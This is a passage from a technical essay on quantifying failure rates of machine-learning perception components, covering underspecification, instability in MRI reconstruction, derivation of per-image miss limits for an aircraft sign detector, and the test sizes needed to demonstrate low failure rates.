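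Jordan's results mostly agree with those of D'Amour and colleagues. In both studies, the seed hardly affects the overall failure rate under familiar conditions but affects it much more under unfamiliar ones. On ordinary ImageNet images, D'Amour and colleagues found about as much variation as random errors would produce. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary images and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, whose images differ markedly from the training photographs.

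Exceptions occur even under familiar conditions. When Jordan repeatedly fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large to recognize paraphrases, the estimated standard deviation across runs was 2.08 points, about ten times that of the smaller BERT-Base. A team therefore can't assume that its own training procedure varies little from run to run.

Underspecification hardly weakens a failure-rate claim if the operational profile is exactly right, because the installed model has a definite failure probability under that profile, however other models from the same training procedure behave. It becomes a problem when the profile is slightly wrong. Suppose the same procedure produced the detector from the earlier fog example, here called A, and a second one, B. The two airports are the same as before, with 1% of encounters in fog at one and 20% at the other.

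| | Missed in clear air | Missed in fog | Overall, 1% fog | Overall, 20% fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.10% | 1% | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| Detector B | 0.06% | 5% | 0.11% | 1.05% |

No test with 1% fog, however large, would distinguish the detectors by their overall failure rates. But at the foggier airport, detector B fails almost four times as often. D'Amour and colleagues constructed a more extreme case in a type of simple network that they could analyse mathematically. The small shift they designed in the inputs roughly tripled one model's error but barely affected others trained in the same way.

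### When the measurement does not settle the answer

Underspecification can arise when there is too little information to identify the right model. D'Amour and colleagues give as one example a textbook epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in the outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so this difference can be estimated from early case numbers, but β and D cannot be estimated separately. Pairs of values that fit the early data equally well predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The missing information eventually becomes available, and studies of patients can provide some of it sooner.

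A sensor can lose information for good. Working out a cause from an observation, such as a scene from an image, is an *inverse problem*. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard gave three conditions for a problem to be well posed:

1. A solution exists.
2. There is only one solution.
3. The solution depends continuously on the data, so that tiny changes in the data can't make it jump.

A problem that violates any of these conditions is ill-posed. For example, a scanner that records only the sum of two pixels gives a reading of 8 for both (3, 5) and (4, 4), which breaks the second condition. If noise produced a reading of −1, no image would fit, because brightness can't be negative, and the first condition would fail too. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, study problems with a similar shortage of data, in which the device takes fewer measurements than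 the image has pixels. This is common in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) because measurements take time and money.

The loss of information puts a floor under the error. Let x and x + z be two scenes that produce the same measurement y, and let R(y) be the reconstruction. R receives only y, so its output is the same for both scenes. By the triangle inequality,

‖z‖ = ‖(x + z) − x‖ ≤ ‖(x + z) − R(y)‖ + ‖R(y) − x‖

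The right-hand side is the sum of the two errors. If both were smaller than ‖z‖/2, their sum would be smaller than ‖z‖, which is impossible. Every reconstruction therefore errs by at least half the size of z on at least one of the two scenes. This holds for a neural network of any size and for a human expert who has only the measurement. In the two-pixel example, z is (1, −1), with length 1.41. The best compromise is (3.5, 4.5), which is 0.71 from both images.

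*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to every scene that could have produced a given measurement, allowing for noise. These scenes form the *feasible set*. The distance between the two scenes furthest apart in the set determines how large the unavoidable error can be. The paper's algorithms approximate this distance from a mathematical description of the measuring process and a collection of realistic scenes, without knowing the true scene.

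That distance is the size of an error, but a failure-rate objective also depends on how often errors occur. Suppose an error at least half the size of z counts as a failure, and a share q of the cases that give the measurement y contain the detail z. A reconstruction that always omits z fails in a share q of these cases, and one that always includes it fails in a share 1 − q. Choosing between these at random gives a failure rate between the two, and the compromise halfway between the scenes always fails. The lowest possible failure rate is therefore the smaller of q and 1 − q.

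An ill-posed problem is compatible with a low failure rate. If the detail is present in one case in a thousand, a reconstruction that always omits it has a failure rate of only 0.001 per scan, which might well meet the target. But if the detail is a tumour, the reconstruction removes it from the image of every patient who has one, so the failure rate per tumour is 1. A target is close to useless unless it states which of these rates it limits.

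### What the reconstruction experiments found

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six neural networks that reconstruct images from MRI or CT scans. They searched for tiny changes to the input that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible, using an algorithm that started from a random change and adjusted it step by step, with a penalty on its size. Changes that people could barely see seriously distorted the images from several of the networks. The smaller distortions were perhaps more worrying, because the false features looked plausible enough that a doctor might not dismiss them.

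The researchers also added small but clearly visible details, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT". A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of these details. An MRI network called Deep MRI kept them, although its training images had contained nothing similar. However, Deep MRI was also one of the networks that tiny changes badly disrupted. A third test gave the networks more measurements than they had in training, which should help. Of the five networks that could accept the extra measurements, only Deep MRI improved, while three got worse and one stayed about the same.

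At least some of these failures were avoidable. Antun and colleagues gave the same disturbed inputs to established methods, which rely on general assumptions about images instead of training data, and those methods remained stable. They included the comparison to confirm that the instability came from the networks and not from the underlying problem.

Gottschling and colleagues explain why a more accurate network can be less stable. Suppose two images differ by 1 unit while their measurements differ by only 0.001, and a network recovers each image to within 0.1. Its two outputs must then be at least 0.8 apart, so the network amplifies the difference in its input by a factor of at least 800. Learning to separate scenes that the scanner barely separates therefore makes a network unstable. Gottschling and colleagues conclude that networks can have lower errors than the established methods but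 lose stability in the process, and that a bigger improvement brings more instability. A developer who compares models only by average error could therefore choose the less stable one.

Antun and colleagues could not say how often such failures happen, because they had deliberately searched for bad inputs. They wrote that large statistical tests might show the false features to be infrequent, and that each network and each pattern of measurements would need its own tests. So even these critics leave room for using a measured failure rate to decide whether a network is acceptable.

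Gottschling and colleagues go further and describe instabilities as "not rare events", meaning that ordinary random noise can trigger them with a probability above zero. This claim is too weak to establish a useful failure rate, since a probability of 10⁻¹² would also satisfy it. In their demonstration, they drew 100 random noise patterns and picked by eye the one that caused the worst result, then repeated this with 20 patterns and with one. The network introduced a false dark area. This is good evidence that the failure does not require an attacker, but one image is not enough to estimate a rate.

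Clinical figures exist, but they are hard to interpret. Iagaru and colleagues quote a study of Deep Resolve Boost, a reconstruction method for accelerated MRI, which found new artefacts in 84.8% of the accelerated image sequences and rated image quality as good or fair in 94.5%. The failure rate is therefore 84.8% if any new artefact counts as a failure, or 5.5% if only a poor image does. Neither figure measures wrong diagnoses. In two patients, the new artefacts could have passed for signs of disease, but other images from the same examinations confirmed there was no lesion.

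Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a reconstruction is always realistic and always consistent with the measurement, it cannot insert false details larger than a certain size, which depends on the measuring process and on which scenes are possible. Such a reconstruction could always meet a requirement that forbids only false details above that size. They also prove that small false details are unavoidable for reconstructions that react too little to changes in the measurement, and for consistent reconstructions whose possible answers cluster too closely.

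### From scans to camera images

A camera also loses information. A small sign nearby can fill the same pixels as a large one further away, and a parked truck can hide a sign altogether. The half-size bound is simpler for a detector, which chooses between answers instead of producing an image. If two scenes give the same image but require different answers, the detector is wrong on at least one of them.

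Suppose low sun turns 1% of the images from one taxiway into the same white patch, and a tenth of those scenes contain a "no entry" sign. A detector that reports no sign for the white patch is wrong on 0.1% of the taxiway's images and misses every washed-out sign. A detector that reports a sign for the patch misses none of them but gives a false warning on 0.9% of the taxiway's images. If both mistakes are weighted equally in training, training favours the detector that reports no sign.

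The instability results carry over less directly. Antun and colleagues regard image classification as a different problem from reconstruction, because stable methods exist for MRI, whereas a yes-or-no classifier will always have points where a tiny change to the scene flips its answer. The failure rate depends on how much of the operational profile lies close to such points.

Ill-posedness does not explain most perception errors either. D'Amour and colleagues note that in many perception tasks the input contains enough information to recover the right answer with high certainty. People can usually read a sign from a photograph, which suggests that when a detector misses the sign, the photograph still contained enough information to detect it.

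Real accidents do not always fit clearly into one category. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which they attribute to a rare combination of a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle. It is unclear from that description whether the camera image still contained enough contrast to tell the truck from the sky. If it did, better training might have prevented the crash. Otherwise, the car needed another source of information, such as radar. Radar has its own ambiguities, such as the false echoes from manhole covers that Rueß and Burton mention.

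### Which errors more data can remove

If the detector misses snow-covered signs because its training set has hardly any, more pictures of them should help. This is the easy case, but collecting more images at random is slow. If such signs make up 0.2% of encounters, a team would need about 50,000 random images to get 100 that show them.

More data of the same kind helps less with underspecification, because all the candidate models already do equally well on it. BiT had far more training data than ResNet-50 and was more accurate on every test in the table, but its copies still diverged on damaged images. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for the behaviour the application needs, and using training methods that restrict the choice to models with that behaviour. For the two detectors above, this means testing in fog separately and rejecting detector B.

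Extra training data can make reconstruction unstable. Gottschling and colleagues describe a class of MRI-like problems in which adding two training images, possibly almost identical to existing ones, turns an optimal method into an unstable one. The remedy in these cases is to change the method.

No number of training images will reveal what is behind the white patch, but with enough of them the detector can learn that a tenth of such scenes contain a sign, and choose the answer more likely to be right. The remaining failure rate is usually called *irreducible*, but it is irreducible only for that camera and that requirement. A second camera at a different angle, or an earlier frame taken before the glare, may show whether there is a sign. Changing the requirement to let the detector report that its view is obscured may also reduce the failure rate.

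*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) sorts uncertainty into four levels. The first and lowest is uncertainty "inherent in reality", a description that does not allow for a change of camera. The second is statistical confidence, which improves with more samples. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth whether anyone understands the structure of the situation at all. Probabilities are well founded only on the first two levels. The white patch belongs on the first, because a team can count how often it hides a sign. A kind of sign that nobody on the team has thought of belongs on the fourth, and the team cannot start counting it until somebody thinks of it.

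A team can roughly estimate its floor by training on increasing amounts of data. Suppose the detector misses 0.9% of signs after training on 10,000 images, 0.5% after 20,000 and 0.3% after 40,000. These figures fit a constant 0.1% plus a part that halves each time the data doubles. If the pattern continues, 80,000 images would bring the rate down to 0.2%, and no number of images would bring it below 0.1%. The floor might come from the camera, but also from wrong labels or a network too small for the task, so someone should look at the images the detector still misses. If people can read those signs easily, the camera is not the cause. If they can't, and the target is 0.05%, the team needs a better camera, a narrower set of operating conditions, or a good reason to relax the target.

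## Deriving the model's target from the system's target

The last example assumed a target of 0.05%. A model's target should follow from a limit on something that can hurt people, such as an aircraft taxiing into a closed area. But that limit is set per flight hour, while a detector's error rate is measured per image. To convert the limit into a per-image target, a team has to make an assumption about how failures combine, and that assumption can change the target by a factor of a thousand.

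Pai works through the whole conversion for the "no entry" sign detector. The detector is part of an emergency braking system that can warn the crew or apply the brakes itself, but Pai considers only the warning. The system and most of the figures come from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, whose safety assessment Pai partly corrects.

### Giving the component its share

The case study listed two hazards for the warning function: the system is unavailable and the crew doesn't know, or it gives a warning when there is no sign. It treated a missing warning as an instance of the first. Pai objects that a system can be running normally and still fail to warn of a real sign. Trained models often fail this way, so the analysis should treat a missing warning separately.

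The next step is to build a fault tree. In Pai's tree, the warning malfunctions if the cockpit warning system or the braking controller malfunctions, or if other hardware fails. The controller malfunctions if the sign detector's output is wrong. Any one of these events is enough to make the warning malfunction, so the analyst adds their probabilities. The sum may overstate the probability of a malfunction, because events can coincide, but it can't understate it, even if the events are dependent. By convention, analysts leave errors in ordinary software out of fault trees, but Pai includes the detector's errors because they too have a probability.

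The function is allowed to malfunction at most once per 1,000 flight hours, or 4 × 10⁻³ times per average flight of four hours. The case study allocates a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to missed signs. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so the limit per sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai calls this a limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft encounters one sign while taxiing out and one while taxiing in.

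The hazard does not determine the tenth, so a team could give the detector more and the display less, as long as the total stays within the limit. Dong, Huang and colleagues also work from hazards to a fault tree in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), and expect that a model may need several rounds of retraining to reach its allotted level.

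*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes a similar division for systems under IEC 61508. Software failures normally don't count toward that standard's limit on random failures, but the paper proposes counting a trained model's errors toward it. In its example, a SIL 1 function may fail on at most 0.1 of demands, with 0.05 allocated to the hardware and 0.05 to the model. The hardware's limit is therefore half what it would be if the model's errors weren't counted.

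Their example model sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the model calls everything above a boundary z "right". If it is dangerous to call a left object "right", the probability of a dangerous error is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The team has only estimates of m and σ, so it uses a pessimistic limit for each and adds γ, the probability that the true value is even worse. The model's budget then has to cover α + 2γ. For instance, 0.05 could be split into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

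With these figures, the boundary has to lie 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. Braband and Schäbe leave SIL 4 as an exercise. Its limit is 10⁻⁴, so the same proportions give α = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and a boundary about 4.06 standard deviations above the mean. Few samples contain objects that extreme, so the claim would depend on the measurements being normally distributed. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known.

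The proposal is slightly at odds with Schäbe's later doubts about assigning a rate to systematic failures. In 2020 he and Braband avoided the problem by treating the model's behaviour as random. Pai's argument from random inputs seems to me the safer basis for the same budget, because it also works for a deterministic model.

### Deciding which outputs count

The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* states that the component's requirement at this stage should be independent of any machine-learning technology or metric. It should describe what the component has to do to control its contribution to the hazards. Someone then has to decide which outputs violate the requirement.

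Pai defines failure at two levels. For a single image of a sign, the detector's output is a hit if both the label and the box around the sign are right, and a miss otherwise. The component confirms the sign if at least six of 12 consecutive images are hits, in any order. A single miss is therefore harmless by itself, and the dangerous failure is seven or more misses in a group of 12 images.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish harmless from hazardous errors in cars. A detector that misses a vehicle close ahead may cause a crash, but missing a distant one may have no effect. They therefore define hazardous patterns of errors for each driving situation and count only those. In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, and its software drops a vehicle after nine missed frames in a row. Calculation and simulation showed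 that braking must then stop for about five more frames to cause a crash. The hazardous pattern is therefore at least 14 misses during the approach, which lasts up to 55 frames.

Engineers can write probabilistic requirements down exactly. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes a tool that translates them into formal logic. It also describes a test of the tool on an aircraft perception system from industry, for which 19 of the 21 requirements were probabilistic.

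EASA's concept paper of March 2024 outlines the conversion in nine steps. The applicant lists the component's failure modes, chooses metrics that conservatively estimate the probability of each, and adds margins because performance on new data may be worse. The code that runs after the model usually reduces those probabilities, so the applicant then works out its effect. The outline contains no worked numbers, and a footnote describes relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis as "challenging".

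### From one sign to one image

The number 12 comes from the time available. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's assumed reaction time of three seconds, and another 20 metres while braking. The system has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to confirm the sign. Twelve images in that time means roughly ten a second.

Let p be the probability that the detector misses the sign in one image. If misses are independent, the component fails to confirm the sign with probability

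P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. With p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and all six terms add up to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the component's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The component just meets that limit at p = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

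So a detector that misses the sign in one image in ten could satisfy a limit of one missed sign in 5,000. Developers can check such a requirement with a metric they already use: recall, the share of real signs detected. A miss rate of at most 0.1 is the same as a recall of at least 0.9.

The result depends heavily on the details of the calculation. Dmitriev and colleagues required only five hits and used a Poisson distribution instead, which gave a limit of 0.19 per image. Under Pai's formula, requiring five hits with that limit gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice what is allowed.

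Pai also requires that the share of misses in a group of 12 not exceed 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. Three misses would break this limit, because their share is 0.25. If the requirement applies to every group, a detector with p = 0.1 and independent misses would violate it in about one group in nine, although three misses do no harm. The limit therefore makes more sense as a warning level than as a requirement.

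A stricter target shows how heavily this calculation depends on assuming independence. If a missed warning were classed as a catastrophic failure instead of a minor one, the limit would be a million times lower, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sign. According to the formula, a detector would meet that limit with p = 0.016, which means missing about one image in 60. It is hard to believe that such a model could be trusted with a catastrophic hazard just because its answers are counted in groups of 12. EASA does not yet face such claims, since its 2024 paper initially rules out trained models at the two highest development assurance levels.

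### When images fail together

But successive images of a sign are not independent. Suppose the detector misses 8% of images of ordinary signs and every image of the 2% of signs that have low sun behind them. Its average miss rate is just under 10%, so it meets the requirement, but it fails to confirm at least one sign in 50, which is 100 times the limit.

A *beta-binomial* model covers less extreme cases. Each sign gets its own miss rate, drawn at random from a beta distribution, and the 12 images of that sign are then independent at that rate. The probability of exactly k misses becomes

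P(k misses) = C(12, k) · B(k + a, 12 − k + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function and a and b set the shape of the distribution. The average miss rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two images of the same sign is 1/(a + b + 1). With a = 0.9 and b = 8.1, both are 0.1.

With a correlation of 0.1, one miss raises the chance of missing any other image of the same sign from 10% to 19%. About three signs in a thousand now have a miss rate above one half, which makes long runs of misses far more common. Summing the formula from 7 to 12 misses gives 8 × 10⁻³, about 40 times the limit.

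| Relation between images of a sign | Chance of not confirming it, with a miss rate of 0.1 | Miss rate that just meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.124 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻³ | 0.009 |
| All 12 hit or all 12 missed | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Worst possible pattern | 0.17 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last row assumes nothing about dependence. A miss rate of 0.1 means an average of 1.2 misses per sign, so at most 1.2/7 of signs, or 17%, can have seven or more. The share reaches this bound if the detector misses exactly seven images of each of those signs and no images of the other signs. A team that wanted a guarantee for every possible pattern of misses would need a miss rate about 1,000 times lower than the binomial model requires.

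This detector is only an example, so nobody has measured its correlation, but work on road vehicles suggests that a correlation of 0.1 is not pessimistic. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and found that more frequent detections prevented more collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. It found that the length of the gaps between detections, which an average miss rate doesn't show, mattered much more.

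Salay and colleagues also assumed independence when they calculated the chance of 14 misses. They tested a detector that uses laser scans and found miss rates of 5.2% in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. The second rose more because only 67 test frames showed crowded scenes. Combining the two adjusted rates, they put the chance of the hazardous pattern at no more than 10⁻⁴ per stopped car.

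They concede that the assumption holds only for typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind the detector never recognizes. The chance of the hazardous pattern is then at least 10⁻³, ten times their bound, no matter how well the detector does on the other 999.

Their final figure also shows why the unit of a target matters. They multiply the 10⁻⁴ by the frequency of stopped cars to get a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At ten frames a second, that is one crash in about 126 hours of driving. The real rate should be much lower, because the calculation assumes a stopped car at every junction and a crash after every 14 misses. Still, a reader who took the figure for an hourly rate would think it a demanding safety level and underestimate the calculated crash rate by a factor of 36,000.

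### Whether the per-image limit still works

Pai accepts that dependence between images breaks the binomial model's conditions, but replies that the model is used only to specify the requirements. To verify them, a team has to use realistic, dependent sequences of images and check the requirement on the whole component as well as the one on single images.

This is enough to protect the safety claim, provided the team tests the whole component on recorded approaches to signs. If the detector misses every sign with low sun behind it, that test can reveal the problem regardless of the average miss rate. The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign remains valid because it includes no assumption about dependence.

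The reply does not justify the limit of 0.1, because the derivation guarantees that the component meets the safety objective only if misses are independent. Pai claims that the derived requirements meet the objective "by construction" and describe the worst tolerable case, because random behaviour lies somewhere between a perfect detector and one that always fails. But a detector can miss exactly 10% of images in a realistic, dependent test set, and so pass, while the component exceeds its own limit by a factor of 40 or even 500. A supplier whose contract mentioned only the per-image limit could therefore deliver an unsafe component without breaching the contract.

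The limit can also reject a good component. Signs are smallest and hardest to see at the start of an approach. A detector that misses the sign in the first three images of every approach but detects it in the other nine has a miss rate of 25%, yet it confirms every sign.

I would therefore treat 0.1 as a planning figure for the team that trains the model, and make the binding requirement that no more than two in 10,000 whole approaches may contain seven or more misses. This requirement is harder to demonstrate, because 12 images of one sign now count as one observation. Pai's estimate that testing needs about 26,000 independent images applies only to the per-image limit. A team could also set separate limits for conditions such as low sun and snow. Salay and colleagues divide their requirements by condition, and suggest using different formulas for typical and unusual cars.

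### What a miss limit leaves out

A detector that reports a sign in every image never misses one, so false alarms need a limit as well as misses. Requiring more hits to confirm a sign reduces false alarms but increases misses, as the table below shows. The last column assumes that the aircraft taxis for ten minutes without passing a sign and that the detector wrongly reports a sign in one image in ten. Those ten minutes contain about 500 separate groups of 12 images, and the calculation again treats images as independent.

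| Hits needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate that meets the limit | False confirmations in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.172 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.025 |

Requiring fewer hits makes the limit on misses easier to meet, but it gives the crew more needless warnings. With Pai's threshold of six, this detector would give a false warning about every 37 minutes of taxiing. The fault tree includes both false confirmations and missed signs, so together they have to fit within the detector's share of the budget. A miss rate of 0.124 would use up the whole share by itself. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and acknowledges that the present requirements are too optimistic. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which reuses the stopped-car example, also considers only missed detections.

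The classifier in Braband and Schäbe's example has the same problem. Suppose the right objects have the same spread as the left ones, and their mean is four standard deviations higher. With the boundary for SIL 1, the model misclassifies about 2% of the right objects as left. Moving the boundary out to meet SIL 4 raises that share to about half, so the model would be safe but nearly useless. If both kinds of error were dangerous, the model could not meet SIL 4 without a better measurement.

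An average miss rate also gives every miss the same weight. Missing a sign at 30 knots is worse than missing it at walking pace, when the crew has more time to notice. Braband and Schäbe argue that errors should be weighted by importance instead of counted equally, but admit that this may be difficult with large and complex data. Salay and colleagues suggest a separate set of limits for each level of severity. In their example of a car turning left, a faster oncoming vehicle makes the crash more severe, and fewer misses may be enough to cause one. The limit for severe crashes then has its own number and its own definition of a hazardous pattern.

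Finally, a fault tree contains only the failures that a team puts into it, and leaving one out effectively sets its probability to zero. Pai assumes that the camera works, that the images arrive intact and in order, and that nothing in view could be mistaken for a "no entry" sign. These assumptions keep the example manageable, but a real airport may well have a fuel truck with a red-and-white marking.

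Salay and colleagues reserve part of the budget for hazards missing from their list. They suggest that the size of this reserve could be based on a US government catalogue of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and so leaves 0.6%. They note that this assumes automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. That is doubtful for trained models, which may miss a stopped car merely because it has an unusual shape, a mistake people rarely make. Their worked example leaves the reserve as an unknown, so the detector's total has no numerical value either.

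## Demonstrating a failure rate by testing

Suppose a team has to convince an assessor that its trained sign detector fails to confirm the sign in at most two of every 10,000 approaches. The most direct evidence is a test on fresh approaches drawn at random from the operational profile, and the team has to work out how many approaches to test.

### How many tests without a failure

If a component fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a component exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through:

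(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The sign detector needs about 15,000 approaches without a failure. An aircraft that encounters 2,000 signs a year would take seven and a half years to complete that many approaches, and 100 such aircraft would take about four weeks.

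| Limit | Tests needed, no failure | Tests needed, one failure | Failure-free time if one test lasts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 473 | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 47,400 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 340,000 years |

Raising the confidence level requires fewer extra tests than lowering the failure-rate limit p. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence increases the number of tests from 3/p to 6.9/p, whereas a limit ten times lower always requires ten times as many tests.

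### When the test finds a failure

A single failure does not rule out the claim, but it makes the claim more expensive. The team now needs enough tests that a component at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of failing once or not at all. With m = np, the expected number of failures at the limit, this means

e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ 4.74

The requirement rises by 58%, to about 23,700 approaches for the sign detector. This applies only if the team does not change the detector, because the count restarts from zero after retraining.

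The team also has to choose its test plan before it starts. Suppose it plans to run 15,000 approaches, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 23,700 approaches without another. A detector whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the first stage and a 2.6% chance of passing through the extension. Its total chance of passing is therefore 7.6%, so the team would have about 92% confidence rather than the 95% it claimed.

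A test that allows no failures is also prone to rejecting good components. The table compares it with a longer test that allows up to two failures.

| True failure rate | Passes 15,000 approaches with no failure | Passes 31,500 approaches with at most two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 22% | 39% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 97% |

A detector with half the permitted failure rate would therefore fail the shorter test more than three times out of four. To have a good chance of passing, a team needs either a detector with a failure rate far below the limit or a much longer test.

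### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Accumulating three billion failure-free hours is impractical even with many copies running at once, since ten thousand copies would need 34 years. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example logs 90 million hours in 30 years, which even without a failure would support a failure-rate limit no lower than 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A computer can run a trained model on recorded images much faster than real time, but someone still has to collect three billion hours of independent recordings and determine the correct outputs.

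Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot show that life-critical software meets its required failure rate. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, still required too much testing. Running several separately written programs side by side would help if the programs failed independently, but they argued that experiments cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates.

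Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An observer who has no prior view of a program's failure rate and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it a probability of roughly t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has about an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

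The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. If the automated cars' fatality rate is about the same as the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate it to within 20%. That would take about 400 years, and the developers would certainly have replaced the software before the test ended.

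Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as fatalities, so the same fleet could show in about two months that it matches the human injury rate. The arguments from 1993 likewise rule out testing for only part of the safety scale. Demonstrating aviation's limit for failures with minor effects, one per 1,000 flight hours, takes about 3,000 failure-free hours. Demonstrating the limit for major effects takes 300,000 hours, which is expensive but conceivable for a large fleet.

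### Hoeffding's inequality and rare failures

The exact calculation above assumes that each test either passes or fails. Machine-learning papers often use a more general result, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for the average of any independent measurements that lie between 0 and 1. The probability that the measured average differs from the true one by more than a tolerance ε is at most δ = 2e^(−2nε²). Solving for the number of samples gives

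n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai applies this to single images of signs. The detector's miss rate may be at most 0.124, and the requirement for the test is 0.1. He sets the tolerance to half the difference, 0.012. He sets δ to 10⁻³, in proportion to the safety objective, although there is no obvious reason to link the two, since δ is the chance of a misleading test set and the objective concerns missed signs. The test then needs 26,393 independent images.

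That is about four times as many images as necessary. For a miss rate near 0.1, the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, which Pai mentions as an alternative, needs about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and δ. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it has to hold in the worst case, when half the tests fail and results vary the most. Results vary much less when failures are uncommon, but the number of images the inequality requires stays the same.

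The difference is much larger when failures are rare. The next table is for a test with no failures and 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit. It uses the one-sided form of the inequality, with ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ).

| Limit | Exact binomial | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 14,979 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 150 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 1.5 trillion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

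The tolerance ε has to shrink with the limit on the failure rate, and the number of samples grows with the square of 1/ε. Sharper versions of the inequality take the failure rate into account, and for a test without failures they give the same answer as the exact calculation. A team that needs to bound the rate of a rare failure therefore has no reason to use the simple version.

### What EASA asks for

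EASA's 2024 concept paper includes an objective that applicants "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". These bounds apply to the *generalization gap*, the difference between the error a model makes on its training data and the error it will make in operation. As in a PAC guarantee, the applicant has to state a tolerance for the gap and a probability that the gap stays within it.

One of the bounds EASA describes depends on the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the family is. With VC dimension d and N training examples, the bound is

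gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Suppose d is one million, which is modest for a modern network. With a billion training examples, the formula limits the gap to 8.7 percentage points. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁴ would take about two quadrillion examples. EASA acknowledges that for large models such bounds are often too loose to be useful unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data, though it doesn't rule out tighter bounds in future.

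In the meantime, EASA accepts bounds from tests of the finished model, which require a large test set in addition to the training data. For a large network, meeting the objective therefore requires the sample sizes in the tables above. EASA also expects applicants to explain any difference between the metrics in the final test and those behind the bound. It thinks the objective may be even harder to meet for unsupervised learning, where the training examples have no labels, and for now restricts such models to the lowest assurance level that has any safety effect.

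### A proposal to certify 10⁻⁹

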